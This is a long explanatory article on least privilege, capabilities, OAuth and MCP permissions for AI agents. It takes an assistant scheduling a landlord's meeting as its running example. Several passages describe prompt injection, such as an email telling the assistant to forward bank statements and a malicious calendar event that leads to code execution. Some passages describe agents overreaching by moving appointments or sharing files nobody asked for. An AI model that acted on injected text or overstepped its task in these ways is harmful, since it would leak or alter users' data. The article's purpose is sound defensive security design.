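# Least Privilege and Data-Source Permissions for AI Agents

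## What an agent's permissions are and why they matter

Least privilege is the principle that a program or person should have only the permissions its present task needs. Computer scientists stated it in the 1970s for computers shared by many people, and it now applies to AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. Each tool performs one operation, such as reading a message or deleting a file. A permission authorises an operation on a resource, such as reading a particular folder or deleting a particular event. An agent acts with whatever access its user or employer has given it, which is usually much more than any one request needs.

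### One assistant and one small task

A user might connect an assistant to her mailbox, calendar, file store and web browser. She then asks it to find her landlord's last message and put the meeting he proposes in her calendar.

The language model can reach the mailbox only through the application around it, called the host. The host gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines its arguments. The model writes a structured call to one of them, the host executes it, and the model reads the result as text before choosing the next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as this loop of tool calls on a user's behalf. Google's setup guide for its mail tools describes nearly the same task. When a user asks what a colleague said in her last email,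 the agent calls `search_threads` to find the colleague's messages and `get_thread` to fetch the latest, then summarises it. Creating the event for the landlord's meeting takes one more call.

A connector gives an agent the tools for one service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Each service runs a server that lists its tools on request and carries out the agent's calls to them. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the conversation. The standard has spread quickly. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories,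 a growing share of which act on the world.

For mail, calendar and files, the right-hand column below is based on what the AI company Anthropic tells users of its assistant Claude in *Use Google Workspace connectors* and in the tool list of *Gmail*. The browser row describes an agent that clicks and types in the user's own browser session.

| Connection | What the landlord task needs | What the connection allows |
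|---|---|---|
| Mail | Search for one sender; read one thread | Search and read the mailbox; draft, send, reply, forward; relabel threads, mark them as spam, create filters |
| Calendar | Create one event; perhaps check that the hour is free | View the user's calendars and shared ones; create, change and delete events; invite people and answer invitations |
| Files | Nothing | Search and read files; upload, share, move and trash them |
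| Browser | Nothing | Open pages, click and type on any site where the user has logged in |

This request doesn't need two of the four connections, and it uses only a small part of what the other two make available. Some of the unneeded operations can also have effects that last after the conversation ends. For example, a mail filter would keep sorting messages long after the landlord's meeting.

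Anthropic promises that Claude mirrors the user's existing permissions, and Google promises that its servers inherit them. This stops an agent from showing an employee a file the employee could not open. It does not narrow the gap in the table, because the agent can still be allowed to do everything the user may do. Anthropic adds that Claude retrieves only the minimum information it needs, but this describes how the model behaves and is not a limit that would hold if the model behaved differently.

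### The principle and its companions

The standard wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is one of eight design principles in the paper's opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. In one of the paper's examples, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to a manager, who is the person who should decide.

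They give two reasons for the principle, and both apply even when there is no attacker. The main one is that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. The other is that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse.

Three of the other principles matter most for agents. The first is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A user or program starts with no access, and someone has to justify each permission added. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a legitimate user who lacks a permission will soon be refused and complain, whereas if a designer forgets to forbid something, everything appears to work and the hole may go unnoticed for years. An agent setting that is off until the user turns it on applies this principle.

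Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then. An "always allow" button remembers a result in the same way.

Psychological acceptability requires an interface easy enough for people to apply the protection correctly and routinely. The controls should also match the user's idea of what she is protecting. If she thinks "let the agent see my landlord's email" and the control reads "Gmail: on/off", she has to translate her intention into that setting, and Saltzer and Schroeder expected such translation to produce errors.

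Complete mediation and psychological acceptability are fairly compatible when a machine does the checking. An operating system can check every file access without interrupting the user. Agent products often ask the user to approve an action instead, so each extra check takes some of her attention. The Model Context Protocol requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before they invoke any tool, although the protocol itself cannot enforce this. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should deliberately apply the 1975 principles to agents, and they warn that people will refuse to adopt a burdensome mechanism or will disable it. Users seem likely to respond this way to a consent prompt before every tool call.

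### How spare permissions do harm

The agent may make a mistake. It might find a message from last year's landlord instead of the current one, read "Thursday week" as this Thursday, or overwrite an existing appointment instead of adding a new one. The harm depends at least as much on the agent's permissions as on the mistake. An agent that can only create events leaves a wrong entry in the calendar, which the user can remove. If it can also change and delete events, it may destroy the user's only record of an appointment they no longer remember.

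The agent may also overreach, which means doing something the task did not call for, even if it does it competently. After finding the message, it might write back to accept the meeting, move a dentist's appointment that clashes with it, or share the lease from the file store because the landlord mentioned it. I doubt that any definition can cleanly separate overreach from helpfulness. Most users would be glad of a warning about the clash, but fewer would want the agent to move the appointment.

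The third danger is prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Someone who knows the landlord's name could send a message with a plausible meeting time and, below it, a line telling the assistant to forward the user's recent bank statements. Security researchers treat this as a case of the confused deputy, a program whose legitimate authority another party gets to use. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user has authorised the agent to read the inbox, but strangers can also use the inbox to address the agent. The same is true of calendars. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool descriptions describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious event description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

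Filtering out all instructions from incoming text would not work, because the agent needs some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that agents routinely and usefully adjust a task to what they read. The landlord's message should determine the time and place of the event, but not whether the agent sends mail. Whether text should have such influence depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task, and current agents track neither reliably.

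Withholding a permission helps against both errors and attacks, because the agent can't take the action whatever its reason for trying. Attacks are more dangerous because an attacker picks the most harmful action the agent can take, while an error could involve any of them, more or less at random. An unneeded permission to forward mail therefore adds little risk when the only danger is a mistake, but a great deal once strangers can send mail to the inbox.

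Least privilege is also not a complete answer. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks on agent products, including Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and recorded which security principles each one violated. They marked at least four as failures of least privilege and most as failures of information flow, where data reached a place it should not have. They chose the cases to show variety, so the proportions do not measure how common each failure is. The cases do suggest that an agent with well-chosen permissions can still leak data if it is legitimately allowed both to read private data and to send data out.

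### Why agents strain the principle

Granting only the privileges a job needs requires knowing what the job is. This is manageable for a phone app. On Android, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe, a developer usually builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions it needs, and an analyst can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. An agent has no such declaration and no fixed program to inspect, because the model chooses the steps only after the user writes a request.

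The paper's example is a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. GitLab is a service where programmers keep code and track problems. Least privilege here would let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and touch nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. The user then asks the agent to summarise the same issue as well. The software can wipe the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is secure but discards what the agent had learned. Alternatively, it can extend the old policy while the context contains text by other people, which may influence the extension. The paper leaves this as an open research problem.

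In the landlord task, permissions that look excessive at first can also become reasonable as the task develops. If the message offers two times, the agent needs to read the calendar to see which one is free. If it says that the address is in the tenancy agreement, the agent needs to read the file store. And if the user reads the result and types "tell him yes", the agent needs to send mail.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought that provisions for changing who may access what were at least as important as provisions for stating it once. They also noted that much complexity enters when running programs request the changes, as agents ordinarily do.

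The way services express permissions does not suit agents either. Services commonly define access through scopes, which are named sets of operations that an access token allows. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient, the content or the task, while a user who asks an agent to "summarize and send the report" gives only a goal, from which the software must infer the operations. Zhang and colleagues add that hand-written policies become outdated as a plan changes, and that an agent may disclose sensitive information merely because it misread an ambiguous instruction.

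An agent's tools can change after a user approves them. Android Authority reported that Claude's Gmail connector, which previously let the assistant check and summarise mail, could now also send it. Users who approved the earlier version had agreed to less than the connector can now do. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and recommend asking for approval again whenever it happens.

### Where access can be limited

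The earliest opportunity to limit an agent's access is when someone connects a source. On Claude's workplace plans, an owner must enable the Google connectors before any employee can sign in to them, and each user can then turn individual connectors on or off. At that point, the user knows which service she is connecting but not what she will ask the agent to do next month. For the landlord task, she could turn off files and the browser without losing anything she needs, but she could not turn off access to only the emails unrelated to her landlord.

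The next type of permission is a rule, a decision made in advance about a kind of action. Anthropic lets users set some tools to "Always ask", and lets workplace owners decide whether members may allow certain actions to run without asking each time. Unlike a switch for the whole mailbox, a rule can treat reading mail differently from sending it, but it doesn't specify which messages or recipients are allowed.

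When the agent proposes an action, the details are known, so the host can show the user the exact event it is about to create and let her allow or refuse it. Under the current version of MCP, a server can also respond to a call by requesting confirmation, then wait for the reply before proceeding. A model may make the decision in the user's place. In Claude's Auto mode, actions can run without asking the user unless an automated check flags them or the organisation requires approval, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision should be made at the tool call, when identity, intent and policy can be considered together. A broad credential granted at the start gives permission before anyone knows the intent.

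That credential is also a point of control. Unlike the others, it is enforced by the service, whatever the model or its host does. Its weakness is that the permissions it grants are coarse. Google's setup guide lists two Gmail scopes, and neither is limited to a particular sender. It also lists three calendar scopes, which all appear from their names to be for viewing. An agent with exactly those scopes could read the user's appointments but apparently could not add the one she asked for, even though the guide lists scheduling meetings as one of the servers' uses.

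Administrators can narrow a credential in other ways. For a connector shared by a whole workplace channel, Anthropic advises them to create a separate Google account, which has no access until someone shares particular folders and calendars with it. This is a fail-safe default in the 1975 sense. It works better for folders than for limiting access to one correspondent's emails in a personal mailbox. Surapani and colleagues describe a more ambitious system that grants authority only when a specific action requires it, after checking that action against policy.

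In practice, these limits depend on one another. According to Anthropic, if a user asks Claude to edit a Google document while the relevant connector is off, Claude prompts her to connect it and then continues with the request. The agent cannot proceed without her approval, but she sees another prompt in the middle of a task she wants finished. If people approve nearly every prompt they see, a source that starts switched off may not stay out of the agent's reach.

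## How operating systems limit what a program can reach

Designers of shared computers had to stop one person's program from reading or destroying another person's files. They built so many separate mechanisms for this that *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) proposed a single model to cover nearly all of them. Lampson also observed that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply equally to programs, since a program can be faulty or malicious no matter who runs it.

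### The access matrix

Lampson's model is a table with a row for each subject (a person or program that can act) and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In the small matrix below, which adds a flatmate to the landlord task, the agent has only the rights it needs for the task.

| | Landlord's email thread | Emailed bank statements | Calendar | Tenancy agreement |
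|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | read, reply, delete | read, forward, delete | read, create, change, delete | read, change, share |
| Flatmate | none | none | read | read |
| Agent | read | none | create | none |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems don't store the whole table. Many store each column with its object, as an access control list. The calendar's list would give the user full access, the flatmate read access and the agent permission to create events. A system can instead store each row with its subject, as a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it. The agent would hold two, one for reading the landlord's thread and one for creating calendar events.

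Lampson also gave rules for changing the table. The owner of an object can add rights anywhere in that object's column. Another subject can copy a right to someone else only if that right has a "copy flag". This restriction is meant to stop an untested program from giving away access it has received. If the agent's right to create events had no copy flag, the agent could not pass that right to a second agent.

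*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent only in a snapshot of permissions at one moment. Many computer scientists have concluded that the two designs are equivalent in general, because the rows and columns of the access matrix hold the same information. In a system with access control lists, a program refers to a file by name, and the system looks up the right separately. The lists must also name their subjects, so administrators prefer subjects that are few and stable, and in practice use people's accounts rather than individual running programs.

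An agent usually has no row of its own in the table. If it runs under the user's account, it has all of her permissions. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential, and the request succeeds if the account has permission to open the file. They compare this to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to go through.

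### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of what goes wrong comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and calls it nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

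A user learned that the billing file was named BILL and gave the compiler that name as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence to write to that file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

A stricter check of the compiler's identity would not have helped, because the request did come from the compiler, which was allowed to write in SYSX and had to do so to record its statistics. The operating system needed to check on whose behalf the compiler was writing. Hardy says that the compiler "serves two masters": it had some authority from the user who ran it and some from the licence, and it had no way to specify which to use.

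The compiler's programmers could not have fixed this by checking file names either. People had good reasons to send output outside their own directories, so the compiler could not refuse every file there. Refusing everything in SYSX would not have worked, because the directory did not have that name when they wrote the code, and somebody might have a legitimate reason to put output there. A rule against BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to extend it for each new one.

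Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using. This would have blocked the request for BILL. But some programs turned out to need more than two authorities, and some authority did not involve files. By then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT and none for the rest of SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability to write to that file, so the compiler could not overwrite it for them and would not need to compare file names.

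Miller and colleagues add that making a program choose which authority to use is not quite enough, because a program might try each authority it holds until one works. That program can still overwrite BILL. The error becomes impossible only when nobody can name an object to the program without also supplying the right to use it.

### The same error in an agent

The stranger whose email tells the agent to forward the user's bank statements is like the Tymshare user who typed BILL. He can name the statements but has no right to them. The agent supplies that right because it is connected to the mailbox. The mail service confirms that the request carries the user's authorisation and forwards the statements. A stricter identity check would again change nothing, since the request does come from the user's agent, which may have good reason to forward mail on another day.

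If the agent held only the two capabilities in the matrix, the attack would fail even if the stranger's text completely fooled the model. The stranger can write any name in an email, but he cannot include a capability he doesn't have.

This protection is weaker when the task requires the dangerous rights. If the user asks the agent to email her bank statements to her accountant, the agent must be able to read the statements and send mail. A stranger's message might then cause the agent to send them to a different address. Hardy's compiler could avoid the equivalent mistake because a programmer could write code that always used one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. Miller and colleagues argue that a program acting for several parties is safe only if it keeps each authority tied to its purpose. A language model can't guarantee this, because the user's request and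 the stranger's message both influence its next action. The user would need to grant a narrower permission, such as the right to send mail only to the accountant.

Capabilities also lose much of their value if they are ordinary text. Some systems represent a capability as a secret string, such as a file-sharing link that works for "anyone with the link", and whoever learns the string gains access. An agent that constantly reads and writes text can easily copy such a link into the wrong message.

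### Weaker copies, withdrawal and audit

Attenuation means passing on a weaker capability than one's own. For example, a user with full control of her calendar could create a small intermediary program that accepts only requests to create events, then give the agent a capability for that program. The agent would use it as if it were the calendar. The intermediary could also reject events outside the next month or stop after creating one event.

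An intermediary also addresses the oldest objection to capabilities, which is that they are hard to revoke. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a user, Doe, who gives another user, Smith, a capability for a file and then remembers that the file contains something confidential. Doe can't disable Smith's capability, so he may have to destroy the file, which disrupts everyone else who uses it. With an access control list, he would delete Smith's name. If Doe had given Smith a capability for an intermediary instead of the file itself, he could switch off the intermediary, which would also disable any copies Smith had passed to other people. Miller and colleagues trace this method to work by Redell in 1974.

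Some researchers nevertheless claimed to have proved that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that these proofs covered only who holds which access rights and left out what a program such as the intermediary does with its rights.

Another objection is that Smith can give copies of a capability to people Doe has never heard of. In 1984 Boebert described such an attack on a system with secret and public levels. A program at the secret level may read public data but must not write to it, since that would leak secrets. In the attack, a public program has a capability to write public data and stores a copy of it in a public file. The secret program reads the file, obtains the capability and uses it to leak secrets. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can copy capabilities wherever they can copy data. Nearly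 all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the secret program could read the file's data without receiving the capability. In these systems, a program can also pass a capability only to a program it already has access to, so the designer can isolate a group of programs by giving them no connection to anything outside the group.

The objection about auditing can be answered only in part. To list everyone who can reach a file, Doe would have to search the whole system for copies of its capability, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought that intermediaries would help only slightly. An access control list provides this information at once. But listing everything that one program can reach means searching every object's access control list, whereas a capability system keeps that information with the program. A user who wonders what she has exposed to her assistant needs this second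 list, so the case for capabilities is stronger for agents.

Miller and colleagues did not convince everybody. In a mailing-list post named after their paper, *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each objection with an extension to the model. In the same discussion, Gutmann (2015) compared the paper to a defence of monorails, arguing that anyone can demolish "myths" with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. Leichter's complaint seems unfair about revocation, because the intermediary used to revoke access is just another program that holds a capability. Gutmann's complaint is stronger, because the most widely used operating systems still rely mainly on accounts and access control lists.

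### Capsicum, seL4 and SELinux

Hardy helped build KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities, and reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access control lists. He warned that adding capabilities to a traditional system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues still added capabilities to Unix so that they could adapt existing programs, including several standard utilities and the Chromium web browser.

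When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system gives it a number, called a file descriptor, to refer to that file. A file descriptor is already close to a capability. Capsicum, built for the FreeBSD operating system, lets a program limit what it can do with each descriptor, for example to reading only. It also adds a "capability mode", in which a program can no longer open files by name and can use only the descriptors it already holds or that another program passes to it. A program can therefore open what it needs, enter the mode and only then process untrusted material. If an attacker uses that material to take control of the program, they get only the few descriptors that remain.

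seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that uses capabilities throughout, even for memory. A program can make a weaker copy of a capability, and the kernel records which copies came from which original, so that one command can revoke them all. Researchers have also produced a machine-checked proof that the kernel's code follows its specification.

Both designs concern what one program may hand to another. SELinux, an addition to Linux that originated at the US National Security Agency, lets an administrator set limits on what programs can access. On an ordinary Unix system, the owner of a file decides who may use it, and any program she runs can make that decision for her. SELinux adds a second check by labeling programs and files and comparing each access with the administrator's policy. Computer scientists call this a mandatory control because neither the user nor her programs can override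 it. A policy could prevent a mail program from reading the user's password files even though it runs under her account. This gives the mail program its own row in the matrix, but someone has to write the policy in advance.

Administrators tend to write such policies about system resources, but users often want something more specific. Anderson (2017) notes in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* that operating system designers have traditionally focused on privileges such as loading code into the kernel, while users may want to share one contact or let someone manage one calendar.

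### From installation screens to the file picker

Phones brought these decisions to ordinary users. Android and iOS isolate each app from the others and from the user's data, so every app has its own row in the matrix, and that row starts nearly empty. The user then has to fill it in by deciding which permissions to grant.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) describes how Android at that time showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app. If they accepted, the app could use the camera, the microphone or anything else on the list at any time afterward. iOS instead asked when an app first tried to use a resource. Android adopted this approach in 2015 with version 6.0.

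When an app requests permission at first use, the context helps explain the request. A person who has just pressed "find restaurants near me" can see why the app wants her location, which is much harder to judge on an installation screen. But the answer usually persists, so once she agrees, the app has much the same standing access as if she had approved it at installation. Asking every time would avoid this but produce far more prompts, which people learn to dismiss. In *How To Ask For Permission*, Egelman, Finifter and colleagues (2012) proposed that designers choose the method separately for each permission, and their preliminary evaluation suggested this would reduce the number of warnings.

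Roesner and colleagues wanted to remove the separate permission question. In their design, the operating system supplies buttons that apps place in their own screens. When the user presses a camera button, she also grants permission to take the picture, so the system takes one and gives it to the app.

The file picker works the same way. An app displays a system-owned button labelled "Choose content". When the user presses it, the system opens a window showing her files, which the app can't read. She selects one, and the system passes only that file to the app. The picker gets no access to the file's contents. By 2012, Mac OS X and Windows 8 had adopted this approach for files. In confused deputy terms, the user's choice identifies the file and grants the app access to it in one act.

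An app could try to trick the user into pressing a button, so the system has to make sure each press is genuine. It activates a button only when the button is completely visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and it doesn't let apps simulate clicks in other apps. It also controls the button's appearance. In a test of an alternative design, in which the app drew the buttons and only a label beside the cursor was trustworthy, participants fell for 87% of the attacks, and most said they had not noticed the label.

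Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps to see how many could manage with such buttons. They found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, location and contacts, 62% of which needed only temporary access in direct response to a user's action. With some redesign, such as letting the user schedule regular access, only five apps would have needed permanent access. In a survey of 186 people, most of them men with smartphone experience, most participants thought that an app should not be able to use the camera or send a text message before they pressed the relevant button, though they cared less about location.

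The design still has weaknesses. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious game could trick players into pressing location buttons by using them as the circles in tic-tac-toe. *AWare*, a later proposal for protecting phone sensors, describes four kinds of attack that remain possible because users cannot verify which operation they authorise when they press a button.

### What carries over to agents

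Giving a program its own row in the matrix also works well for AI agents, especially those that run commands on the user's computer. The operating system can confine the agent, and every program it starts, to one folder. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is better than relying on the model to refuse, because a working kernel check gives the same result each time. If a model correctly denies forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can keep trying to find the 1% of cases where it fails.

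Attenuated capabilities also suit agents in principle, but, as in the GitLab example, it is difficult to know in time which ones to grant. Sharma and Grossman (2026) say in *AC4A* that current agents tend to get access to all of a service or none of it. In Capsicum, a program collects its rights before it touches anything untrusted, an approach that is attractive for the landlord task. The agent would receive the right to create an event, lose the ability to obtain any more rights, and then open the message. But if the landlord offered two times, the agent would have to go back to the user for permission to read the calendar.

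Agent developers can easily copy the practice of asking for permission at first use, but it works less well for agents than for apps. Someone who gives a map app her location can roughly predict how the app will use it next month, but she can't predict what an agent will do with access to her mailbox.

The picker suits an agent when the user already knows which item she wants to share. She could open the landlord's message, select it and ask the agent to put the meeting in her calendar, and the agent would never need access to the rest of the mailbox. However, she asked the agent to find the message, which requires searching before anyone knows which one to share. A picker would leave that search to her. Roesner and colleagues' picker does include a search box, which sends a query to each source and shows the results in the system's own window. An agent could perhaps fill in the query and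 leave the user to select the result. This would work for one message but would be tedious for forty.

Agents that control a browser or desktop click and type as a person would. This is a problem for Roesner and colleagues' design, which depends on the system correctly identifying which clicks came from the user. If an agent can press the "Choose content" button and select a file, the click no longer shows what the user wanted. The system would have to distinguish the agent's input from the user's and not treat the agent's clicks as permission.

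Many agents also work when the user isn't looking. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends that phones authorise background access separately from access that follows a user's action, and most of what an agent does resembles background access. Roesner's dissertation describes a different design for devices such as augmented-reality glasses, which observe continuously and receive few explicit commands. In this design, real-world objects specify their own access policies. A shared folder or mail thread could similarly carry a policy on what agents may do with it, but its owner, not the agent's user, would set that policy.

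The kernel can stop an agent from opening a file on the user's laptop, but the user's mail and calendar are usually stored on other companies' servers. A request to read the landlord's message and a request to forward the bank statements both leave the laptop as encrypted traffic to the same mail service. SELinux or Capsicum could block the connection entirely, but only the mail service, or software that handles the agent's tool calls before encryption, can allow one request and refuse the other.

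## How organisations grant access to people, services and agents

When a mail or calendar service receives an agent's request, it has to decide whether to carry it out, usually based on little more than the attached credential. Organisations had this problem long before agents, because their employees and their own software also use data on remote servers. They now control agents' access using the methods they developed for people and software, with mixed results.

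### Roles, attributes and temporary access

A company with thousands of employees can't maintain a separate list of permissions for each one. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as "accountant", and gives each employee the permissions of their roles. Attribute-based access control, as Surapani and colleagues define it, evaluates facts about the person, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Separation of duty keeps one person from holding two permissions that would be dangerous together. Just-in-time elevation grants an extra permission when a job requires it and withdraws it soon afterwards.

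| Method | A rule for an employee | A rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | An accountant may read and enter invoices. | An agent with the role "invoice reader" may read invoices. |
| Attribute-based | A manager may read a personnel file if the employee is on her team. | An agent may read a document labelled "internal" if the user who started the task may read it. |
| Separation of duty | Whoever enters an invoice may not approve its payment. | The agent that investigates a fault may not delete files. |
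| Just-in-time | An engineer may administer the live database for 30 minutes after a colleague approves. | An agent may write to one code repository for 20 minutes. |

Roles are easy to review, but they bundle everything that someone in the role might need. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, observes that companies typically give agents a fixed set of credentials by role, so an agent holds every tool its role might need during every task. Setting a role's limits correctly is also hard. Noyan produced 600 synthetic workplace tasks, labelled each with the minimum permissions it required, and compared them with a company policy that set a ceiling for each role. Noyan found 46 violations of those ceilings, which fell to 3 after the tasks and the policy were revised together.

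In its July 2026 guidance on agents, Microsoft recommends much smaller roles, each built around one task, such as "Create a draft ticket". It also describes how teams depart from this practice. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the agent only has to find problems. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems too, it grants more access than the work requires instead of redesigning the role.

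Attribute-based rules can be more precise. For example, a rule could let an assistant read only mail from the landlord's address, if the mail service supported it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering an attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, for use with agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, note that it supports delegation and lets events trigger policy changes. But attribute-based rules only work if somebody has labelled the data correctly.

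Separation of duty may protect less when agents replace people. A dishonest accountant needs a second person's help to pay a false invoice, and that person may refuse. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same malicious document may well make the same mistake. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and an extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes privileges.

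Just-in-time elevation seems to suit agents best, because their needs change often. Microsoft advises organisations to give an agent a minimal role, add permissions for a particular workflow and withdraw them automatically when the workflow ends. Extra access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice. A person or system also has to approve each elevation, and if that is the user, she has more prompts to answer.

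### From the consent screen to the API call

Most large online services let outside software reach a user's data through OAuth, a standard that lets her authorise an application without giving it her password. When she connects her calendar to the assistant, the host sends her to the calendar company's authorization server, the system that issues credentials, with a list of the scopes it requests. The server asks her to sign in and shows a consent screen describing those scopes. If she accepts, the server issues an access token, a string that represents her authorisation, and the host attaches it to every later call. Before creating the landlord's meeting, the calendar service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover creating events.

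The authorization server fixes the scopes when it issues the token, before the agent has read the landlord's message. Until then, the host can request less access, the server can grant less than the host requested, and an employer can limit what its employees may approve. The user often has to accept or refuse the whole list, although some services let her untick individual items.

The service also applies the user's own permissions. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token has its owner's access, further limited by its scopes. A token with the `admin:org` scope gives no administrative access if its creator does not own an organisation. The same scope can therefore give an agent far more access when an administrator approves it than when a junior employee does.

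The Model Context Protocol applies OAuth to agents, but it makes authorization optional. Under the specification, servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from the environment, which often means a key stored in a settings file. A remote server should specify the scopes needed for the current request, and the host should request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the host requests every scope on the server's published list. This list is meant to contain the minimum for basic use, but if a developer carelessly lists every scope, hosts will request them all by default.

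The specification also ties each token to one server. A server must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass them on. Without this rule, the operator of a malicious calendar server could take the token the assistant sent and try to use it to access the user's mailbox.

If a token's scopes don't cover an operation, the server rejects the call and lists the scopes required. The host should then request a new token that covers both those scopes and the ones it has already requested. An assistant that first read a calendar, then had to create an event and later delete a duplicate, would end up with permission to do all three.

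This flow, known as step-up authorization, saves the user from approving the same scopes repeatedly. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says the July 2026 edition clarified the rule with long-running agent tasks in mind. But the flow only adds scopes, so over several months a token that began with minimal permissions can come to cover everything the agent has ever needed, even if every request was reasonable. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, sets a ceiling on permissions when each task begins and doesn't let step-up requests exceed it. If the agent needs more, someone has to authorise a new task.

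### Acting for a user or under its own identity

The landlord task uses delegation, in which the agent acts with its user's authority. An agent can also have its own identity, with permissions assigned directly by an administrator. This is the natural choice when no user is present. In Silverlock's example, a finance team's agent runs every night, compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a channel.

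Each approach has problems when used alone. With plain delegation, the agent can do whatever the user's token allows, and the service's logs may not distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. An agent that uses only its own identity can become a confused deputy for anyone who can give it instructions. If a personnel agent can read every salary, an employee who isn't allowed to see her colleagues' salaries can ask the agent for them.

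Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, lets the service check both the user's identity and the agent's. The host sends the user's token to a token service, which issues a new one for the agent. The new token can cover fewer operations or work with only one service. It can identify the user as the person the agent acts for and record the agent in a separate field, the "act" claim. If this agent passes work to another, the next token can list the second agent as the current actor and keep a record of the first. Silverlock points out that the exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower token, because the authorization server's policy determines what it issues.

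Once the service knows both identities, it can allow only what both the user and the agent may do. Suppose a manager asks her company's personnel agent for help:

| Operation | Manager may do it | Agent may do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her team's holiday requests | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another team's salaries | No | Yes | Refused |
| Delete a holiday request | Yes | No | Refused |

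If the service checked only the agent's permissions, the manager could see salaries that the company has withheld from her. If it checked only the manager's permissions, a malicious instruction in an employee's message could make the agent delete requests. The effective permissions are therefore those that the user and the agent share, *U* ∩ *A*, where *U* is the set of the user's permissions and *A* is the set of the agent's. These are still broader than one task needs, so Silverlock also limits the agent to the permissions approved for the task, *T*, which gives *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*. The owner of the data can restrict these permissions further.

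The intersection does not settle every case. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. She may be allowed to read each source but learn something from the combination that the organisation would not have told her. When an agent answers in a channel shared by five people, using the requester's permissions may reveal a document to four people who can't open it, while using only the permissions all five share may leave the agent unable to help. Silverlock treats access for several people at once as a harder problem than access for one.

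### Service accounts and agent identities

Silverlock argues that service accounts, which many organisations already have for their software, are poorly suited to agents. Companies created these accounts for long-lived programs such as payroll systems, and they often have broad permissions and keys that rarely change. An agent may finish its task in minutes, but the key stays valid, and anyone who finds a copy in a log or settings file can use it.

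Sharing an account between agents makes this worse. The account needs every permission that any of the agents needs, so each agent gets the permissions of all the others. The log shows which account was used but not which agent used it. An administrator who wants to stop one agent has to disable the account for all of them or replace the key everywhere. Microsoft warns that shared secrets erase accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete.

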